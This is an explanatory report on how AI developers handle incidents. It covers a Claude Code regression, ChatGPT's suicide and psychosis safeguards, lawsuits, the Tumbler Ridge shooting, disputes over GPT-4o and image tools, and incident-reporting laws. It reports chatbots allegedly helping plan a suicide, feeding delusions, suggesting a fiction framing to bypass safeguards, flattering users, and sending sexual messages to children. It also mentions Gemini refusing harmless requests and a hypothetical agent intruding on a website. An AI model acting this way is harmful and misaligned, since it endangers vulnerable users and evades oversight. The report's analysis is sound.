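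Anthropic already knew that medium effort gave slightly worse results, but it misjudged how much its users would mind. Better measurement would therefore not have settled whether to make the change. Volunteers who used Claude Code for difficult engineering could have warned Anthropic, whereas users on average might have preferred the shorter waits. A promise like OpenAI's to announce subtle changes would have added little, since Anthropic did announce this one.

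Anthropic's promises in 2025 were mostly about its servers, where that year's faults had occurred. Those promises may have helped in 2026, when the company says it could immediately confirm that its servers were working properly. But a live evaluation that sends single requests to a working server will not detect a harness that deletes reasoning from a long session. To catch that fault, Anthropic would have had to promise to test the whole product as people such as Willison use it.

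Anthropic's new promises closely match the 2026 failures. More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public, a practice that could have exposed the deletion bug, and it will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt. Any change that might reduce the model's intelligence will also get a longer trial and a gradual rollout. That last rule depends on engineers recognising such a change in advance. They had designed the deletion of old reasoning as a one-time saving for idle sessions, and might well have considered it too minor for the rule.

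## Conversations that signal danger to a person

A user who tells a chatbot about wanting to die has not broken a rule, and the product may be working as its developer intended. The usual remedies for misuse and quality failures are therefore poorly suited to these conversations. Closing an account can interrupt a fraud, but it may also deprive a suicidal person of encouragement to call for help. Improving the chatbot's answer can help, but the person was often in danger before it replied.

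Planned violence is closer to misuse because it threatens other people and breaks the product's rules. But a banned user loses only access to the chatbot and still has the plan, and perhaps a weapon.

Signs of danger are ambiguous. A description of a school shooting may come from a novelist, a frightened pupil or someone planning an attack. Sometimes the meaning depends on what the user wrote weeks earlier in a different chat. Delusions can also build up gradually across chats, for example when a chatbot's replies each evening give a little more support to a user's belief that the neighbours are spying on them.

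### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives October 2025 estimates of the share of users who show each of three kinds of warning sign in a week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Zeff's *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025), so these shares can be converted to numbers of people.

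| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together.

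To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, had outside clinicians review them, and searched real conversations for those signs. The estimates count people whose messages showed the signs, without diagnosing them. OpenAI also accepted some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. Wrongly flagging one user in 2,000 would add 400,000 people a week, which is most of the psychosis estimate. OpenAI did not publish its error rate, and it warned that the estimates could change significantly and might not be comparable with later ones.

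The figures don't show that ChatGPT makes people ill, since many users were probably unwell before they opened it. But a good average isn't enough with this many people at risk. Even if 99.9 per cent of the 1.2 million people who show suicidal signs each week got a suitable reply, 1,200 would not.

### What the developer does

OpenAI has described its responses in more detail than most developers. They run roughly from the mildest to the most intrusive:

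1. ChatGPT tries to reply safely. It should refuse dangerous details and avoid endorsing a delusion. In OpenAI's example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model says that no aircraft can do this, takes the fear seriously and offers ways to calm down.
2. A separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, so that ChatGPT can take them into account in a new chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) calls these notes "safety summaries". OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.
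3. The product moves sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.
4. ChatGPT gives the user local crisis lines and encourages them to contact a friend, a professional or, in the most serious cases, the emergency services.
5. Software estimates whether the user is under 18. If so, the user gets a more protected version, as OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explains.
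6. If a teenager has linked their account to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent to signs of acute distress. The parent does not get to read the conversations.
7. ChatGPT can end a chat in which someone keeps returning to the idea of seriously hurting another person, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. OpenAI announced this step on 30 October 2026, for introduction over the following weeks.
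8. Trained staff review flagged conversations. They can close the account and, if they see a danger to other people, refer the case for a decision about contacting the police.

The last step in responding to a conversation differs for suicide and violence. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reported that OpenAI directs suicidal users to professional help rather than reporting them to the police. This is sensible as a general rule, because a suicidal adult may need someone to talk to, and fear of a police visit could stop them from saying anything.

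OpenAI has looked for people other than the police to contact, and in April 2026 it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact who could be notified. The OECD's *OpenAI Develops ChatGPT Feature to Alert Trusted Contacts During Mental Health Crises* (2026) points out that a false alert could cause distress and expose private information. But the user chooses the contact in advance, which makes the intrusion easier to defend than an unexpected call to a relative. It would be wise to let users change the contact easily, since a trusted partner can become the source of the danger.

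When age-prediction software mistakes a child for an adult, the child loses the extra protection. An adult mistaken for a child has to prove their age through an outside company, Persona. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI's October post doesn't give the number of users wrongly placed in the version for minors.

### Do the safeguards work?

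To evaluate its October 2025 update, OpenAI estimated how often replies in real use fell short of its guidelines, asked clinicians to compare replies to difficult messages, and had software grade more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

| Area | Fall in poor replies in real use | Fall in poor replies, as judged by clinicians | Acceptable replies in automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
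| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the previous version of GPT-5, so the columns don't measure the same improvement. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. Still, the replies probably improved, because all three methods showed an improvement.

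The new model failed 9 per cent of the suicide tests, which were hard cases by design, so its failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. Long conversations had been a particular weakness. OpenAI had acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that safeguards could break down in them and that classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. By October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95 per cent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

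OpenAI introduced the safety summaries later. In tests across several conversations, it found that they improved the rate of safe replies by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. Without the starting rates, it's hard to tell how many failures remain. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good but leaves room for mistakes about a particular person. If a summary wrongly records that a crime writer has threatened someone, ChatGPT may treat the writer as a possible danger in later chats.

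All these results come from OpenAI and measure what the model wrote, not whether fewer people came to harm. To measure harm, the company would need to know what happened to users after they closed the app. Outside research from before the update was less favourable. Denver7 mentions a study that called for "further refinement" of how the major AI companies' chatbots deal with mental health.

### Lawsuits over suicide and delusion

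In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT helped him plan it. OpenAI denies responsibility. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* (Silberling, 2025) reports that, according to OpenAI's court filing, ChatGPT told Adam to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months and he got around its safeguards. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI, Adam had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts years before he started using it.

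ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and still have given harmful replies in between, so the count does not disprove the parents' main allegation. Adam's history makes it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death. But people with such a history most need the safeguards, and a developer can expect some of them to try to get around a refusal.

The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) and another legal group filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California in November 2025, alleging that ChatGPT fed delusions and acted as a "suicide coach". According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the plaintiffs' main claims are that GPT-4o had a defective design, that OpenAI failed to warn users about psychological dependence, and that it was negligent. They say OpenAI could have built a safer model, for example by making it end conversations about self-harm. A court has since coordinated some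 of the California cases into one proceeding, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work*.

Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, faced similar claims earlier. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that a character had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the product had caused the deaths.

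In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The suit, which also names Altman, alleges that he and the company marketed ChatGPT as safe, including for children, and failed to warn of its dangers. Claims about marketing may be easier to prove than the families' claims, because a state can argue that a statement misled the public without showing that the chatbot caused a particular death. Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice.

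### Apple's removal of Talkie

Companies other than the developer can also withdraw a product. In late November 2026, Apple removed Talkie, an app made by the Chinese company MiniMax, from its App Store worldwide. Talkie offers AI companions, often with romantic undertones, according to Reuters' *Apple Pulls MiniMax AI Chatbot From App Store Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026). *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026) reports that the app had 11 million monthly users.

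Parents in Australia and the United States told Australia's ABC News and Britain's Bureau of Investigative Journalism that they had found sexual and abusive messages from Talkie's characters to their children. Apple removed the app after the reporters asked it for comment, citing sexual content. IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026) notes that Apple and Google had both listed the app as adults-only, but thousands of children had reportedly used it.

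An age label did little to keep minors out. Apple's removal of Talkie was also only partial, because an app taken out of a store normally stays on the phones of people who already have it. Talkie was still on Google Play that week, where people had downloaded it more than 50 million times. Users of Talkie and its Chinese counterpart reportedly averaged more than 70 minutes a day on them, which left plenty of time for a harmful relationship to develop before a parent looked at the phone.

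### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Its automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it. In a letter to a Canadian minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that leaders overruled some who wanted to report it.

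Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

The families of seven victims sued in April, and 30 more people who were at the school sued on 2 September. According to Bond, their central allegation is that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the company's public relations side overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, the executive the plaintiffs name, took part in the decision. British Columbia and the local school board filed their own suit on 21 September. The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with her government (Weichel,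 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT aided the attacker. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) cites reports in the magazine Mother Jones that the chatbot suggested presenting violent scenarios as fiction to bypass its safeguards, and praised an ammunition device the attacker had made.

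OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. Its motion, which became public on 7 December, accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Those numbers support OpenAI's argument that the model usually resisted, but they also suggest that her conversations contained many signs that something was wrong.

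OpenAI adds that Van Rootselaar disliked ChatGPT's cautious replies after updates in autumn 2025. She wrote that she would switch to another company's AI, and her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90 per cent. If OpenAI's account is right, the safeguards limited what ChatGPT gave her but also left OpenAI with less of her activity to monitor.

### Should a developer have to warn the police?

Therapists have had to face this problem for decades. In *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case, California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. OpenAI argues that it has no such special duty. A good argument for giving developers one has to establish four things:

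1. The developer can recognise a serious threat.
2. A warning gives the police a real chance to prevent the attack.
3. The developer is involved closely enough to owe the victims something.
4. Reporting such threats does more good than harm across all users, not just in the case that ended in a shooting.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI saw enough danger to ban the account. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account under the looser criteria it has since adopted. This suggests that OpenAI's threshold, rather than a lack of information, prevented a report. It doesn't prove that the original decision not to report was unreasonable, because OpenAI wrote the letter knowing what had happened, and dozens of other accounts may have looked just as alarming and led to nothing.

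It is much less certain that the police would have stopped her. They could have talked to the family and checked whether she had access to guns, or found no crime and left. But the eight-month gap is a strong reason not to wait for an "imminent" threat. Someone can be dangerous long before they choose a date, and an early warning gives the police more time.

OpenAI is right that it differs from a therapist, who has clinical training and a limited number of patients. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and doesn't know them personally. But it also differs from a telephone company, because its product takes part in the conversation and its staff had read the flagged messages. A duty could begin when a trained reviewer concludes that a threat is credible. Developers then wouldn't have to judge every angry message, but they would have an incentive to review fewer of them, so a law would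 also have to require reasonable monitoring.

The hardest part of reporting users to the police is the effect on people who were not planning an attack. Suppose one in 20 of the people a developer reports is planning one, and the police stop half of those attacks. Preventing one attack would then take 40 reports, 38 of them about people who were not planning anything. Most people would accept 38 brief police interviews to prevent a school shooting, but they might not accept 38 arrests. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities held for 54 days after OpenAI passed on conversations in which he had allegedly discussed killing his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Developers should send both sides of a conversation, because a violent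 message can mean something different if the chatbot had proposed writing a story.

Some users may also stop confiding in chatbots. Al-Sibai recorded an angry online reaction in 2025 when people learned that OpenAI might report them. That reaction doesn't show that anyone stopped seeking help, but it's reasonable to worry that some will. Someone who has unwanted violent thoughts but would never act on them has good reason to stay silent if mentioning them might bring the police, and the chatbot then can't direct that person to a doctor.

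These drawbacks are reasons against reporting users based on a classifier alone and against routinely reporting suicidal users. They are much weaker reasons to oppose a narrow duty to report when trained reviewers find a credible danger of serious violence to other people, even if the victim and date are unknown. The Tumbler Ridge case supports such a duty, although one case can't show how many false alarms the duty would produce.

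### What OpenAI's policy and the law require

OpenAI's current policy is close to that narrow duty, but it is voluntary. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A conversation can meet that threshold even if the user doesn't state a target, a method or a time. Staff assess serious cases against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult ones.

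OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, a little over two a day. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about one referral for every 4 million users. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether it reports too many people or too few.

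Legal requirements are weaker than the policy's commitments. In September, *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) reported that no court had ever applied a duty to warn to an AI company. With the Tumbler Ridge motion, the question of whether that duty applies is now before a federal judge in California. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI is making a similar argument in Florida over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned.

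Other duties are clearer. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page records 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks, and to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. The procedure must include referral to a crisis service, but the law does not require operators to call the police.

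## Public criticism of a product that works as designed

Making a chatbot more cautious with vulnerable people can make it less pleasant for everyone else, and some users will complain even though the chatbot is working as designed. People who make this kind of public criticism are rejecting the developer's choice, so the developer has to decide whether to change it.

To distinguish criticism of a product's design from a complaint that reveals a hidden fault, a developer can show the disputed output to the people who designed the feature. If they would have approved it beforehand, the critics are disputing the designers' judgement. If the output surprises them, engineers should look for a fault.

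A company can also face complaints about a deliberate choice and a fault at the same time. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected to losing the old model, while others found the new one stupid. Sam Altman said the next day that the software that picks a model for each request had broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (Willison, 2025). Repairing that software did not address the complaints about losing GPT-4o.

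### Four disputed products

| Product | Main objection | Developer's reaction | Did the remedy meet the objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | Historically false pictures | Google paused the feature about three weeks after launch | Yes, but users lost all images of people |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | Sudden loss of a model that people relied on | OpenAI promised its return within about a day | Partly: only for paying users, and for six months |
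| Meta's Instagram photo tool, July 2026 | Use of people's faces without asking them | Meta withdrew it after three days | Yes, for new images |
| Google Earth's image tool, July 2026 | Realistic fakes in a product that people use to check facts | Google withdrew it after a day | Yes, until Google brings it back |

Google's chatbot Gemini added ethnic variety even to pictures of historical groups such as German soldiers of the 1940s. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had deliberately tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players may not want them all to look alike. The tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google defended its aim but admitted these two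 faults in execution, which makes the historical pictures a quality failure. Some critics rejected the aim itself, so more accurate pictures would not have satisfied them.

The GPT-4o dispute was more purely about a choice OpenAI had made. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that ordinary users got no transition period, and the older models disappeared from an account once it received GPT-5. Altman promised on 8 August to bring GPT-4o back. By 12 August all paying users had it and had been promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

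The remedy was incomplete, since free users did not get GPT-4o back, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) adds that by late September ChatGPT could move a sensitive conversation to another model, whichever one the user had selected. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that users' feedback had shaped the newer models, which offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

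Fifteen days is short notice for someone who has built a business routine around a model. The previous August, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* had argued for at least several months' notice. Before the announcement, users had no date to plan around, although OpenAI could reply that they had known since August that the model might be retired. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had also said he would love to keep GPT-4o if there was no major reason to retire it.

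Meta's tool let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness in a generated picture. The feature was on by default, and Meta did not notify the people depicted, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Meta first defended the tool by saying that it blocked violent, sexual and defamatory images. This did not address the objection from the talent agency CAA and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which wanted the company to get consent even for harmless images.

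Meta could have met this objection by making the feature opt-in for each account holder. It instead removed the feature, a decision SAG-AFTRA called "the responsible thing to do" (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*). The removal stopped new images from being generated. Opting out had not removed existing ones, according to the OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026).

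Google Earth's AI image tool invited users to zoom in on a place and "type whatever you want to see". NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports that the researcher Henk van Ess requested images including a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and that the tool refused none of his requests. Google first replied that it blocked harmful topics and marked every image with SynthID, an invisible watermark that other Google tools can detect. The next day it withdrew the feature while it worked on "stronger guardrails".

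The weak filters were a fault, given that Google said it blocked harmful topics. Van Ess also objected to the design, because Google was putting a tool for making fakes inside the product people use to check whether pictures are real. *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (Hong, 2026) also quotes his warning that an official can now dismiss a genuine photograph of an atrocity as AI. The official can do this without using the tool, because everyone has heard of it. Better filters would not solve this problem. Moving the tool to a separate app would help more, although forgers would still have other means. NPR describes earlier fake images of a damaged American base in Bahrain, apparently made by combining Google Earth pictures with Google's AI.

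### Are loud complaints representative?

Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, or about one for every 110,000 of the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the start of the dispute. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days, which came from only 381 accounts. These figures show that some people cared intensely, but not how many others agreed with them.

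Usage data also cover users who don't comment publicly, but the data are easy to misread. OpenAI justified the final retirement of GPT-4o partly by saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. But only paying users could choose it. If one user in 20 pays, that figure is equivalent to 2 per cent of the users who had the choice.

Overall growth is even less informative. In Heath's *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, an interview for The Verge, Turley said usage was growing well during the backlash. In Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, Altman said revenue from the API, the service through which other companies build on OpenAI's models, had roughly doubled in 48 hours. But new users can hide the departure of old ones, and API customers still had access to GPT-4o. Turley acknowledged that the data might not capture how power users felt.

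Cancelling a subscription takes more commitment than posting a complaint. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* describes users who announced that they had cancelled, and a developer can check such claims against its account records. If 20,000 subscribers cancel on a normal day and 26,000 cancel on the day after a change, the change may have caused about 6,000 of those cancellations.

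A small increase doesn't prove that everyone else is content, since some may have no suitable alternative. Lai argues that many protesters saw their companion as inseparable from ChatGPT, so they could not imagine moving it to another service and demanded its return instead. Only 2.3 per cent of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives.

Surveys can reach people who neither post nor cancel, but a random sample may miss the affected users. With 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users choosing GPT-4o on a given day, a random sample of 1,000 would include one of them on average, and there is a 37 per cent chance that it would include none. The developer should therefore survey the affected users separately and consider their share of all users when interpreting the answers.

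For some complaints, it hardly matters whether the critics are typical users. NPR's reporters easily made fake satellite images of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and of a flooded US Capitol. Those two images were enough to show what the tool allowed, and they would have been no less dangerous if a survey had found that 99 per cent of Google Earth users were satisfied.

Developers can also test what users say about a change. Many protesters said GPT-4o's successors were cold, but no published study had measured this. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) did so and concluded that the successors were not less empathetic. Users can be wrong about what changed and still have lost something they valued, such as a familiar style. A developer that only made the new model more sympathetic might fix the wrong thing.

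### Should developers follow user preference?

The argument that a developer should give users what they want has four premises:

1. Users know better than the developer what is useful to them.
2. The developer can find out what users as a whole prefer.
3. The consequences fall mainly on the users who make the choice.
4. What users prefer is good for them, or at least theirs to decide.

The GPT-4o dispute supports the first premise. Altman admitted that OpenAI had assumed almost everyone would welcome the upgrade. Lai quotes a creative professional who called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business". OpenAI could not have learned from a benchmark how much that person's routine depended on the old model's behavior.

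The second premise is weaker, because the users who speak up are only some of the users. Turley said that ordinary users had consistently asked OpenAI to choose the model for them, while power users wanted the full list. OpenAI kept the simple version as the default and added a setting that showed more models. A developer that can offer both options doesn't need to know which one most users prefer. The remaining objection is that keeping an old model available takes computing power.

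The third premise fails for Meta and Google Earth. Someone who makes a picture of a stranger from Instagram may love the feature, but the stranger loses privacy. Meta could have asked each account holder for consent. Google doesn't have that option, because nobody can consent on behalf of everyone who relies on satellite images to learn about a war.

Labelling the images might not protect these people. Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, told Hong that ordinary disclaimers often fail to stop users from following harmful AI advice. Her research is on text, so it is only weak evidence about images, but an invisible watermark is unlikely to do better.

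Users may also prefer what is bad for them, as when they highly rated the flattering April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a monthlong study by OpenAI and MIT of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. ChatGPT may not have caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may use chatbots more, but a developer still can't treat heavy use as proof of benefit.

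This is a reason to change how a model treats dependent users, but a poor reason to remove the model overnight. Willison cites the researcher Casey Fiesler's point that people who already rely on a model for life advice could suffer if they lose it without warning. Not all the protesters were emotionally attached, either. Lai found signs of attachment in about 27 per cent of posts and of dependence for work in about 13 per cent, with some overlap.

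User preference should usually decide matters such as tone and working habits, where users bear the consequences. It should count for much less when the product exposes other people to harm, even if the feature is popular.

### Explanation, apology, reversal and silence

There is little research on how these responses affect trust in AI companies. Among the posts in Wu's collection that made a specific demand, 46 per cent wanted OpenAI to disclose, explain or take responsibility for its decisions, and 42 per cent wanted access to GPT-4o. Only 1 per cent asked for compensation or similar redress. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu has not yet checked how reliably it identifies demands, so the small gap between the top two means little.

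Lai found that 16 of the 31 posts describing the change with words such as "forced" also used the language of rights, compared with about 15 per cent of other posts. Together, the two studies suggest that protesters cared about how OpenAI treated them as well as about the model. But neither study measured trust before and after a response, and both looked only at people who used the hashtag. To compare an apology with a reversal, researchers would need to show different responses to similar groups and measure their trust afterwards.

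The four disputes suggest that an explanation helps when it addresses the actual objection. Raghavan told people what Google had intended, what had gone wrong and what Google had switched off, so they could judge whether the remedy fitted the problem. Meta's explanation of its filters did not address consent, and Google's mention of watermarks reassured few of the investigators who relied on Google Earth.

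A company that apologizes should make clear what it regrets. Altman called it a mistake to remove old models suddenly, but he did not say that GPT-4o should stay permanently, so OpenAI could still retire it later with proper notice. Other conduct can undermine an apology. Wu records that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the GPT-5 launch, and that an employee later wrote publicly that they hoped the model "dies soon".

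A *reversal* is the most convincing response when the choice itself was wrong, because people can see that the company has given something up. A temporary reversal may only postpone the dispute. Posting under #keep4o peaked higher around the February retirement than it had in August. The extra six months still gave users time to adapt, and OpenAI could have used them better by announcing an end date at the start.

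Silence can be reasonable for a day or two while a company checks the facts. Before Meta withdrew its tool, its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said only that the company was being "thoughtful" about what to do next. This did little damage because the decision followed so quickly. Google has left its plans unclear for longer. *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Google planned to bring the feature back, but a week later the company did not immediately answer when Fortune asked whether it would return. Investigators who depend on Google Earth need to know before a relaunch whether the feature is coming back, and Google could invite them to test the new guardrails first.

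## Disclosing incidents to the public and to governments

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require AI developers to report some incidents to government offices, but not to the public. The postmortems and threat reports that companies publish are nearly always voluntary.

### What the law requires

Sidhu and colleagues list the triggers and deadlines for reporting incidents under California's SB 53 and Article 73 of the EU AI Act. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes New York's 72-hour deadline, which takes effect in January 2027. The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies sign voluntarily.

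| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if the danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same as in California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
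| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | National authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | Set by each member state |
| EU code for general-purpose models | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | None under the code itself; the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

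Only one of the two European regimes, the one for general-purpose models, clearly applies now. Developers of the most capable models have had a legal duty to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the code gives them one way to meet it. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Article 73, which covers only high-risk systems, was originally due to apply from that month too, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for those systems. A company that sells recruitment software would need to check the current timetable to know whether the 15-day limit binds it yet.

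According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, the EU code also requires a signatory to explain the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. After its first report, the signatory has to send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It also has to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and public databases.

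China's rules focus on content. The institute notes that Chinese providers must remove unlawful AI-generated material, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report to the authorities. The rules could cover a chatbot's political remark that is forbidden in China but would not concern regulators in California.

In all of these systems, the developer first decides whether an event qualifies. OpenAI's internal response plan defines incidents more broadly than the law does. Its staff investigate first, then assess whether the event meets the legal criteria for a report. This order is sensible because engineers shouldn't wait for lawyers before containing a fault. But if the staff wrongly decide that an event doesn't qualify, the regulator may never hear of it.

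The EU code also counts its reporting deadlines from when the company becomes aware of an incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A company that takes six months to notice a problem and two weeks to report it can therefore be on time, while one that notices in an hour and reports after 16 days can be late, even though the second company left people in danger for much less time.

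### Three incidents under these rules

Suppose three kinds of incident happen in early 2027, when New York's law will also be in force. The first is an update that makes a chatbot flatter its users, like the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. In the second, users create sexualised images of strangers on a large scale, as they did with Grok. In the third, an AI agent breaks into another organisation's website while trying to finish a task.

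| Incident | California and New York | Article 73 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update | No | No, unless the model is part of a high-risk system | Only if the developer has reason to link it to a death or other serious harm |
| Mass abuse of an image editor | No | Probably not | Probably, as a breach of fundamental-rights law |
| Agent's intrusion into a website | Usually not | Probably not | Yes, if the breach is serious |

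The American laws don't cover the flattering update, even if it contributes to a suicide. A single death is reportable only if it results from tampering with or stealing the model's weights, or from loss of control of the model. Flattery fits neither case without stretching the meaning of "loss of control". In Europe, the developer would have to report a death within 10 days if it suspected that the model had contributed. But it may have no way of knowing that a user has died, because it sees only that the account has become inactive.

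The image editor could harm far more people and still fall outside the American definition, since humiliation is neither a serious physical injury nor property damage. The American duty to report child sexual abuse material would cover some of the images, but not those of adults edited to appear undressed. Under the EU code, the developer would have 15 days to report a breach of fundamental rights.

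Of the three incidents, the intrusion is closest to what California lawmakers intended to cover. It would qualify under the state's law if the model had also deceived its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Breaking into a small shop's website would rarely meet that test. The EU code is broader and sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. But if the intruder is an unreleased model in a company's own test, it is less clear which rules apply. OpenAI says its framework for meeting its legal duties covers released models, and internal ones only "in some cases".

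These laws therefore mostly cover disasters, and a developer could have all three incidents in one year without having to report any of them to California. This may be right for an emergency-services office, which can do little about a model that flatters users. It also means the public depends on voluntary disclosure to learn about most of what goes wrong.

### Do real incidents trigger the rules?

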